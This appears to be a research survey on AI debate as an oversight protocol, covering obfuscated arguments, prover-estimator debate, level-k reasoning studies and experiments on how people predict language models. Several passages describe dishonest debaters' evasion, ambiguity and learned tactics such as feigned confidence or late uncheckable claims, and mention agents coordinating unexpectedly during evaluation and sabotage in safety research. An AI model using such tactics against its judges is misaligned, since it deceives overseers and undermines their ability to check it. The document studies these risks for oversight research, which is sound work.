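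The team was much better at recognising strategies than at predicting them. After playing a number of debates, they could explain exactly how evasion and ambiguity worked and write instructions for building an obfuscated argument. They learned this by arguing the dishonest side. An evaluator who only read the rules, or only judged the debates, would have found it much harder to learn.

It's hard to measure foresight from this history. Nobody wrote down beforehand which strategies they expected, and the team was searching for failures, so the number they found depends partly on how hard they looked. A few people did much of the debating, and they may have been unusually good at deception or unusually bad at honest argument. But informal trials are still useful for showing that a set of rules doesn't work, because a single strategy that reliably wins for the dishonest side is enough to show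 it.

Informal trials are much weaker evidence that a set of rules does work, because an AI debater may find strategies that people don't. Barnes and colleagues thought that, even after a good result, becoming confident about debaters more skilled than humans "seems like a very hard problem". Their honest debaters were also human, so some failures could disappear with AI debaters that are better at finding flaws.

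### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, appeared in 2025 as a reply to this problem. In their protocol Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that her answer is right. Alice earns a small opening reward to the extent that he agrees with her.
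2. Alice breaks her claim down into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. His probability for one subclaim may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. This becomes the claim for the next round, and Alice breaks it down in turn.
4. In each round, the rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the probability that his new estimates imply. Alice gains the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't. In the last round the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

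The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Later rounds carry higher stakes, so a debater who has been honest throughout can recover earlier losses when the other's estimates stop matching.

In the earlier argument with 100 steps, Bob gives each step a probability of 0.99. If he treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so he can doubt the conclusion without finding any particular step suspicious. He can also express his actual belief that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them. Each step still gets 0.99, but the probability that all 100 are true is then 0.

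Alice now has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. She picks a step and says his estimate of 0.99 is too low. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge finds the step is true and she gains 0.01. In the remaining debate, the step is false and she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, whereas under the old rules she would have won 99 of the 100 debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. Bob's strategy requires more computation than Alice's, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. Putting 100 steps in one round is therefore only useful as an illustration, and a real debate would have to spread them over many rounds with a few subclaims each.

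### The stability condition

Bob can use the same doubts against a true argument. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true, and Bob again says one of them must be false. Alice picks any step, correctly says that 0.99 is too low, and gains 0.01. Bob loses almost nothing for rejecting a true conclusion. An opening reward worth less than 0.01 can still leave him worse off, but then Alice's reward for honesty is so small that it may barely affect training.

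The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, where small errors about the subclaims don't add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that Bob's subclaim probabilities imply for the conclusion is always within ρ × ε of the truth when each of them is within ε of the truth. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to be true, ρ is 100, because an error of 0.01 on each step can move the conclusion from certain to impossible.

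Suppose instead that Alice offers 101 true pieces of evidence, and the conclusion follows if most of them are true. Here ρ is about 2. If Bob understates the probability of each piece by 0.01, he can lower the probability of the conclusion by at most 0.02. To lower it to zero, he would have to give at least one piece a probability below one half, and Alice would gain more than 0.5 by pointing this out.

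The original theorem required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. A revision in July 2026 corrected a mistake in the main theorem and changed the definition, so errors may now grow by a factor of ρ at each level of the argument. However, training with d levels may need on the order of ρᵈ debates to tell honesty from lying. With ten levels, where each claim splits into two and both halves must be true, ρ is 2 and training may need about 1,000 debates, and Bob could do as well by challenging claims at random.

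If an argument isn't stable, the main drawback is that Alice can't get credit for some true answers. Bob can still limit her to almost no credit when she lies. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can ruin them, and the paper suggests that debaters could submit them to a computer program for checking. Empirical science may be easier because many noisy studies can support the same conclusion. But a designer who relies on many pieces of evidence for stability has to know that they are independent, and the protocol doesn't check this.

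The theorem has several other limits. Alice must know the correct answers to her own subclaims, or she may be unable to defend a true conclusion. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it builds that strategy by repeatedly consulting the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It does not show whether ordinary training would find the strategy.

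The theorem also assumes that the judge's final verdicts are correct. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that such systematic bias can make the result unsafe even before the debate protocol is involved. He also explained that Alice and Bob need to be the same model or similar models, because a stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

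Barnes doesn't think prover-estimator debate solves the examples she and Christiano described in 2020. She thinks a judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The difficulty was distinguishing them from true arguments that are just as long and delicate, and the protocol mostly doesn't handle those. But she finds it plausible that the honest debaters in her trials used the wrong tactics and could have made their arguments more stable by drawing on independent lines of evidence. Designers who use the protocol no longer have to predict where a debater will hide a flaw, but they do have to predict whether the true answers they care about have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave this question open.

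### Attempts to test the repairs

Cross-examination and prover-estimator debate still need trials with people. AISI lists these trials as open problems in its research agenda, and notes that more recent human debate experiments haven't used cross-examination. It is unclear whether anyone has run either kind of trial since. Irving has said that most of the experiments after the original trials were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer trials in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate over large studies that look for a small improvement. The judges would have to reach very high reliability, as in her own target of 90%.

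Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate with small language models in both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to exploit its mistakes. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models settled into uninformative play or took advantage of the estimator's weaknesses. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models learn in training, and argue that the models' size isn't the only cause.

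This is a good reason not to assume that training will find the strategies in the proof. But the base model had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about each subclaim instead of on the payoffs in the theorem. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how more capable models would play, and it doesn't show whether people could do the estimator's job.

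## Laboratory games: how many steps ahead people reason

The early debate trials showed which strategies surprised the designers, but not how many moves ahead the designers had been thinking. Behavioural economists have measured this kind of foresight in much simpler games, where each player's best move depends on what the others do and the players are all trying to predict one another. A player's choice suggests how many steps of this reasoning they went through.

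### The beauty contest

The best-known of these games is the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other numbers, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. (The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which people guess which faces others will find the prettiest.)

In the level-k model, a player's guess depends on how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, the level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. Researchers use this formula to infer a player's level from their guess, so a guess of 23 suggests two steps of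 reasoning.

In the only equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7 even if everyone guesses 100, so no higher guess makes sense. If all the players realise this, the average can't exceed 66.7, and no guess above 44.4 makes sense. The next limit is 29.6, and after ten rounds it is below 2. Only 0 is never ruled out, and when everyone else guesses 0, nobody gains by guessing anything else.

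In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. Two-thirds of 36.73 is 24.5, so the level-2 players were nearly right, and anyone who had reasoned to 0 would have lost. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* reports almost the same winning target, 24.1, for an internet version.

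### The cognitive hierarchy model

Level-k reasoning makes deep thinkers look rather naive, since a level-5 player assumes that everyone else is at exactly level 4. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, propose a model in which players expect a mixture. Someone who reasons k steps believes that everyone else reasons fewer than k steps, but has accurate beliefs about how common each of the lower steps is. The share of players who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

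f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, about 22.3% of players take no steps, 33.5% take one and 25.1% take two. Together that is about 81% of players, and only around 7% take four or more.

A two-step player in this model expects 40% of the others to guess 50 on average and 60% to guess 33.3. The expected average is 40, so the player guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. Further steps make little difference. Even a player who could reason a hundred steps would guess about 22, because they know that most of the others reason only a few steps.

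In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked people to predict how others had played and found some support for the idea that people expect a mixture of players. Their subjects often expected a few naive players and others who would best-respond to the naive ones.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of beauty contest data. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. In 60 estimates from other kinds of games the median was 1.55, and they suggested 1.5 as a reasonable default for new games. The groups varied a lot, though:

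| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated average steps (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Seniority doesn't seem to help much, since the chief executives did about as well as the 80-year-olds. Game theorists reasoned more than two steps further than either group. But some of these samples are tiny, and the game theorists were probably playing against other game theorists, so they had good reason to expect low guesses.

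### Training and practice

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives figures from an earlier experiment that compared 132 first-year students with 130 professionals who knew game theory well. The students' average guess was 35.57, which corresponds to level 0.84, and the professionals' was 27.73, or level 1.45. Years of training therefore seem to have added about 0.6 of a step to the professionals' reasoning.

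However, these people played in pairs, and in a two-person contest the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 50 and 20, the average is 35 and the target is 23.3, so 20 wins. A player who guesses 0 therefore can't lose and doesn't have to predict anything. Only about 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose 0. Most of the professionals had missed a simple feature of the rules that made reasoning about their opponent unnecessary. This is arguably more relevant to protocol designers than the difference in levels, because a designer's best ideas are often simple rules that remove the need to predict the opponent, like the halving rule in the debate about 1,024 numbers.

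Practice brings people closer to equilibrium without making them reason much more deeply. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each round. The median guess in each group fell from around 30 to between 3 and 10. But when Nagel measured steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps in every round. Three-step guesses did become more common, rising from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. She thought a simpler rule explained the changes better, which was that people aim lower after aiming too high and higher after aiming too low. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

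Incentives may also lead people to reason more steps ahead. In a version of the contest with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues found that raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated number of steps, although only 14 people played for the higher stakes.

### Ability or beliefs about others

A player who makes a shallow guess may be able to reason further. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, point out that someone may be able to follow a long chain of "I think that you think" but doubt that the other players will. A player who could reason a hundred steps might guess 22 for this reason, and beauty contest results alone can't distinguish this person from someone who gets lost after two steps. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) tests researchers' usual assumption that shallow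 play is a sign of limited ability, without relying on separate measures of intelligence or sophistication.

*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* also tests this, using ring games. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and their neighbour's, so predicting the neighbour means predicting the neighbour's neighbour, and so on round the ring. People first played with everyone choosing at once, and their choices were used to assign each of them a level. They also played a version in which players moved in sequence, where acting at the same level took one extra step of reasoning. Anyone able to reason beyond their assigned level should have managed the extra step. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players failed, which suggests that they had already reached their limit. Scores on a short test of cognitive ability supported the division between those who failed and those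 who managed it.

Each explanation therefore seems to be right for some people. The average of 1.5 steps describes reasonably well how people play against one another, but it probably understates how far some of them could reason if they had to.

### Looking ahead when players take turns

Oversight protocols usually take several turns, so games with turns may be a better comparison. The standard way to solve them is backward induction, which means working out the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start.

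In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes the pot grow. Whoever has the last turn should take, so the other player should take one turn earlier, and the same argument applies back to the first turn. If both players reason this way, the first player takes immediately. Nagel notes that when McKelvey and Palfrey ran the game in 1992, people played quite differently from this prediction, both at first and after practice. Players who pass may still be thinking ahead, since a player who expects the other to pass can earn more by passing too.

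Disclosure games are closer to oversight because one side decides what to reveal. Suppose three workers are worth 90, 60 and 30 to an employer, and each can prove it or stay silent. If all three stay silent, the employer pays each the average, 60. The best worker therefore gains by offering proof. That lowers the average for the other two to 45, so the worker worth 60 should offer proof as well, and then only the worst worker has any reason to stay silent. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann note that this unravelling is usually incomplete in experiments, because workers who aren't the worst stay silent too. A level-k model fits the pattern. An AI consultant that leaves out an inconvenient fact resembles a silent worker, and a judge who followed the reasoning to the end would treat the omission as a bad sign. But in the level-k explanation it is the workers who reason shallowly, so it is only indirect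 evidence about judges.

In board games, too, it is hard to infer from a move how far ahead the player looked. Strong players of games like chess probably look further ahead than weak ones, but they also recognise familiar patterns and can play an excellent move without calculating far beyond it. An expert evaluator might likewise spot a familiar trick at once but be no better than anyone else at working out what an AI system will do under new rules. Such expertise would help someone judging an AI system's behaviour more than someone designing the protocol.

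### Language models

Language models usually guess lower than people in the beauty contest. Trencsenyi and colleagues had four models from 2024 play the two-person version. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 29.7, close to the average for human professionals, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 22.9, GPT-4o-mini 15.3 and GPT-4o 11.2. GPT-4o's guesses correspond to level 3.7 on the usual scale. None of the models ever chose 0, the guess that can't lose. The researchers suspect that the models were relying on the many-player version, which is much more common in writing about the game.

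A low guess may therefore reflect memory instead of reasoning, and Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that this is generally true when models play famous games. The published solutions are in the models' training data, so a model can retrieve an answer that a person would have to work out.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports a related problem in a game where players contribute money to a shared pot. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their money and then gradually contribute less. Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes contributed the same amount throughout or increased it, and they didn't stop contributing in the last round, even when the instructions identified it as the last. The models seem to have failed at even one step of backward induction. This failure may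 be limited to these fairly old models, since Teo also cites a benchmark in which 25 models did stop cooperating in the last round of similar games.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed a test to measure depth up to ten steps. Their main requirement, which many older games don't meet, is that each depth leads to a different move. For example, suppose two players are dividing 20 coins and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 20. If a level-0 player demands 15, a level-1 player does best to demand the remaining 5. A level-2 player then demands 15, so a demand of 15 could come from either level 0 or level 2.

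Zhang and Sarkar invented a game for five players in a ring, who each choose a number from 1 to 20. Each player earns the number they choose, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. Level 1 chooses 17, level 2 chooses 14 and level 3 chooses 11.

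The right choice at level 4 is 18, which earns 21 with the smaller bonus. Choosing 20 earns 20 with no bonus, and choosing 8 earns 18 with the larger one. A model that had only noticed the pattern would choose 8. The full sequence from level 0 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and then it returns to 20, so the ring game can measure depth only up to level 9. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games that reach level 10, but a model could solve those mostly by continuing a simple pattern.

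In one condition, the models read a description of how deeply their opponents reasoned and had to play one level above them. In another, they could look up 30 of their opponents' past moves and had to work out the level themselves. The results for the ring game were as follows, using the clearest of three sets of past moves:

| Model | Correct when told the level | Within one level when told | Correct when inferring it from past moves |
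|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 87% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 86% | 98% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 98% | 61% |

When told the level, DeepSeek and Qwen generally matched the target depth across the whole range, while Gemma began to fail at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet matched the target depth up to level 4 and then usually played one level too low, calculating the individual steps correctly but taking the wrong number of them. The prompts may partly explain this, because they described the opponents' thinking in ordinary sentences up to level 4 and gave a level number above that. Sonnet's mistakes began where the wording changed, so Zhang and Sarkar can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth.

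The models did much worse when they had to infer their opponents' level in some of the other games. In a bidding game for a prize, they were right 10% to 18% of the time, although most of their answers were only one level off. In a game about dividing a prize, they were right less than 3% of the time. They also tended to overthink, often reasoning several steps too far even after correctly identifying a level-0 player from its past moves. Across all games and conditions, including two with noisier records of past moves, they chose the right number in only 32% of trials.

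Zhang and Sarkar report that in a set of guessing games given to both models and people, models trained for reasoning got to about three steps and people to fewer than two. This is a fairer comparison than the one between a model's nine or ten steps and the human average of 1.5. The models that reached nine or ten steps were told how deeply their opponents would reason and only had to carry out the calculation, while Nagel's players had to guess. Given the same information, a patient person with a pencil could probably get many of the same answers as the models.

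### From number games to oversight

The same terms can describe an oversight protocol. Suppose a level-0 debater says what it believes, and a level-1 designer writes rules that work well for such a debater. A level-2 debater learns that judges under these rules prefer confident answers, and makes all its answers sound confident. A level-3 designer foresees this and tells judges to distrust confidence. A level-4 debater then learns to add small, careful-sounding doubts to its false claims.

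If designers reason like players in a beauty contest, many will stop at the first set of rules. Stopping at level 2 was nearly optimal for Nagel's players because the other players didn't reason far ahead either. A designer who expects a highly capable opponent has more reason to continue and may do so, since people choose lower numbers when they play against language models. But the ring-game experiment suggests that many people couldn't continue very far.

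However, the main difficulty may be thinking of the possible moves rather than reasoning many steps ahead. In the beauty contest, everyone knows the rules and the possible moves, and each further step is a multiplication by two-thirds. In a debate, a single step can mean inventing an argument that nobody has thought of. The dishonest debaters in the early trials evaded questions and switched between two meanings of "the iceberg". Both strategies are only one step away from honest play, yet the designers hadn't prepared for them. Someone very good at number games could miss both, while a poor guesser with a lot of experience of arguments might foresee them easily.

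AI systems may also reach a deep strategy without reasoning deeply. Nagel's players got most of the way to 0 in four rounds, mainly by correcting their last guess. Over many thousands of training debates, an AI debater could similarly keep whatever wins verdicts and end up with a strategy that looks planned ten steps ahead. A model's low score on a test of reasoning depth is therefore not very reassuring. The designer has to predict the strategy that training will produce, and may not get four rounds of feedback before that prediction matters.

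The judge's position is closer to that of a player in a signalling game, who sees another player's message and has to infer what the sender knows or wants. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data in which players of such games averaged less than one step of reasoning, perhaps because inferring things from a message takes up more working memory than comparing payoffs. They also found that people sometimes reason further when they have to state what they expect the others to do. Designers could try this with little effort by listing the strategies they expect before training begins. This list would also give them a record to compare with what the AI system did, which the early debate trials didn't have.

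## Experiments on how people predict AI players and models

Most players in these number games were predicting other people. Evaluators have to predict AI systems, which may be harder because they can't simply ask themselves what they would do. In some experiments, people play against language models, and researchers infer from the people's choices what they expected the models to do. In others, researchers ask people directly what a model will do and compare their forecasts with its behaviour.

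### Playing against language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest in April 2024. The target was again two-thirds of the average, and the winner got £3, or a share of it in a tie. Each student played first against two other students and later against the language models ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Nobody learned the results until the end.

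The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004). Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average, while just over a third guessed higher, by 7.3 on average. Eleven students chose 0 against the models, up from three against people, which accounts for much of the difference.

Students always played against people first, so practice alone might have lowered their later guesses. In one of the four sessions, the contest against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The evidence for an increase in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7% of guesses, is slightly stronger (p = 0.066).

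Barak and Costa-Gomes classed 12 students, or 16.7%, as having high strategic ability, though the paper elsewhere gives the size of this group as 17. These students had chosen 0 in at least one two-player contest, where 0 can't lose. They could also find a winning guess when they saw their opponents' numbers, and their guesses fitted their forecasts of other students. They seemed more likely than the rest to choose 0 against the models (35.7% compared with 10%), but the difference isn't quite significant.

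Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. More surprisingly, four said the models would cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Cooperation has little point in this game, since sharing the prize doesn't make it bigger.

Both models actually chose 50, the number a level-0 player picks on average. Claude described 50 as a balance between guessing too high and too low. ChatGPT wrongly described aiming for the middle as a strategy called the "centipede game".

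The students who expected deep reasoning were therefore badly wrong, but it didn't cost them anything. If a student guesses x and both models guess 50, the target is

(2/3) × (x + 50 + 50)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9.

The student wins with any guess below 50, ties with 50, and loses with anything higher. A guess of x below 50 wins if the target is below the halfway point between x and 50, which it always is. For example, guesses of 0, 23 and 49 make the target 22.2, 27.3 and 33.1, and each target is closer to the student's guess than to 50.

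A student who expected the models to choose 0 and a student who correctly expected 50 could therefore both choose 0 and win £3. When the two opponents pick the same number, any lower guess wins, so a student who thought the models would act alike could choose 0 without predicting which number they would pick. Choosing 0 is risky only if the models might pick different numbers. If they chose 10 and 50, for example, the target would be 13.3 and 10 would win.

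So neither the students' guesses nor their winnings measure how well they predicted the models. To measure that, an experimenter has to ask students for forecasts and pay them for accuracy. Barak and Costa-Gomes did this for forecasts about other students, which the forecasters made by spreading 17 tokens across ranges of numbers. For the models, they report only guesses and written reasons.

A more recent tournament used stronger models but had a similar difficulty. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had 222 people and 26 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, play a version of the Colonel Blotto game in autumn 2025. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. People played first against one another, then in a pool with some strategies from the models, and finally in a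 pool with 207 strategies from people and 207 from models. People barely changed their strategies when the models joined, yet they took all ten top places in both mixed pools.

People probably did well without predicting the models accurately, because their strategy worked against many kinds of opponent. The models often gave a state about 11 trips, as an even split would. A player who foresaw this could have made 12 trips to each of eight states and won nearly all of them. About half the people instead concentrated on five states, with about 20 trips to each. That also beats an even split, by five states to four, and a win counts the same at any margin.

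### Forecasting a model's choices

For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make choices in nine economic problems and then predict the average choice of an unnamed AI chatbot acting for a human user. Participants saw the exact instructions given to the chatbot and earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of its actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

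| Problem | People's own average | Average forecast for the model | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in a beauty contest | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |

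In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People expected the model to cooperate about half the time, but it hardly ever did.

In every problem, the average forecast was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the model chose. He and colleagues measure this with a score,

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|),

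where P is the average forecast, Y is the model's average choice and X is people's own average choice. A score of 1 means that the forecast matches the model, and 0 means that it matches people. In the beauty contest the forecast was 24.4 away from the model and 2.1 away from people, so r is about 0.08. The highest score in any problem was 0.20.

Individuals also projected their own choices onto the model. If one person's beauty contest guess was 10 higher than another's, the first person's forecast of the model's guess was about 4 higher. People who used AI more often didn't make noticeably better forecasts, and spending longer on a forecast wasn't associated with much less projection.

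In September 2025, a new group of 300 people predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own choices about as much as before, but their forecasts were far more accurate. They predicted an average beauty contest guess of 48.5, and the actual average was 49.3. It is sensible to predict other people from one's own reactions, since this gives roughly the right answer on average, but it works much less well for a model.

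The Americans in the beauty contest greatly underestimated GPT-4o's reasoning, whereas students who chose 0 in the student experiment greatly overestimated the models' reasoning. The two groups differed in background, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the models had also changed. Teo notes that more capable models tend to play closer to equilibrium and less like people. Evaluators who learned from ChatGPT 3.5 that models guess 50 would soon have mispredicted newer models.

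He and colleagues use a simple model of delegation to show how such misperceptions can do harm. Suppose a user's loss from a decision is the square of the error. A user who acts without looking into the details loses 1 on average, and looking into them takes too much effort. An AI system always errs by 2.1, but the user perceives only half of this, expects to lose about 1.1, and doesn't delegate. Its developers then reduce the error to 1.9. The user now expects to lose about 0.9 and delegates, but actually loses 3.6, more than the average loss of 1 from acting alone. An evaluator deciding which checks to hand over to an AI assistant could make the same mistake.

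### Forecasting from earlier answers

Evaluators usually see some of a system's behaviour before they have to predict the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people infer from such behaviour, using about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks from standard tests. In each example, people saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that language-processing software could predict.

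Many models didn't fit those generalisations. A person who solves a difficult algebra problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but the same inference is less safe for a language model. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. Good answers encouraged people to rely on the model for other questions, including ones it got wrong. A certifier's predictions about untested cases may therefore get worse after seeing a model do well on one set of tests.

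### Forecasting from explanations

A model's explanation of an answer might help people predict its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question with the model's answer and explanation, then either predicts the model's answer to a related question or says the explanation isn't enough to predict it. A good explanation should help with many new questions (generality), and the predictions people base on it should match the model's answers (precision).

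Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict how GPT-4, already an old model, would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

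Accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up. When the new question only changed a word like "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without an explanation, often because they assumed the answer would stay the same. When it changed an assumption, as in asking whether a president would visit Berlin if France had no king, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Explanations raised accuracy only to 40%.

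Explanations helped when they gave a rule that the model also applied to the new question, but they sometimes misled people who had been right. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. The rise in confidence is therefore a bad sign for oversight, because evaluators who feel able to predict a system have less reason to keep checking it.

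Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether people can tell which steps in this text affect later ones. Participants saw a step in a model's reasoning along with four earlier steps, and had to say which of the four, if removed, would have changed it. They answered 50 such questions, with no options designed to trick them. As the title indicates, people can read a coherent story into the text that doesn't match how one step led to another. A judge could understand every sentence and still not know how changing one would affect the rest.

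### Forecasting from instructions and research plans

A protocol designer has to predict how an AI will behave from the protocol's rules, before seeing any of its answers. The nearest everyday equivalent is writing instructions for a chatbot and guessing how it will behave. Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) did this for traits such as empathy and sycophancy, and the researchers compared their guesses with measurements of activity inside the model. The guesses correlated positively with the measurements for all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, so people had some idea of what their instructions would do. But they tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, which is worrying for systems that learn from human approval.

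People have even less information for predicting agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users generally didn't know what to expect after sending an agent a prompt. Some hesitated to send one in case it set off a lot of unnecessary work, which the study calls "prompt gambling". None of the users had used an agent before, so experience might have helped.

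Experts in AI research also seem to predict poorly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. A specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could search for papers beat them by a large margin, though it was right only 64.4% of the time. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers also did poorly when they forecast the results of six AI safety experiments.

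These forecasts are about which method works or what an experiment finds, which is different from predicting a debater's strategy. Someone who is bad at guessing which of two methods scores higher could still be good at noticing a loophole in a set of rules.

### Measuring a designer's foresight

Testers of deployed systems also see behaviour they didn't expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had coordinated in July in ways their testers had not planned for.

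An experiment could measure directly how often evaluators foresee such behaviour. It might run as follows:

1. Evaluators read a complete debate protocol, including the rules, the instructions to the judge and the way verdicts become rewards. They also see some debates by the untrained model.
2. Each evaluator lists up to ten strategies they expect training to produce, with a probability for each. The descriptions have to be specific, such as "in at least a fifth of debates, the dishonest side saves an uncheckable claim for its last statement".
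3. The researchers train the debaters several times under the same rules.
4. People who haven't seen the forecasts read the resulting debates, record the strategies they find, and count how often each one appears and wins.
5. The researchers compare the lists and score each forecast.

A standard score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the late uncheckable claim appears, an evaluator who gave it 70% scores 0.09, one who gave it 20% scores 0.64, and one who never thought of it, effectively giving it 0%, scores 1.

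The researchers could then show everyone the same list of strategies, including some that never appeared, and ask for probabilities again. An evaluator who does badly at first but well with the list can assess strategies but has trouble thinking of them. Unlike number games, this comparison would help to separate a lack of imagination from a lack of reasoning depth. The same evaluators could later try to spot the strategies in transcripts and judge the debates, to show whether people who predict strategies well are also good at recognising them and judging debates.

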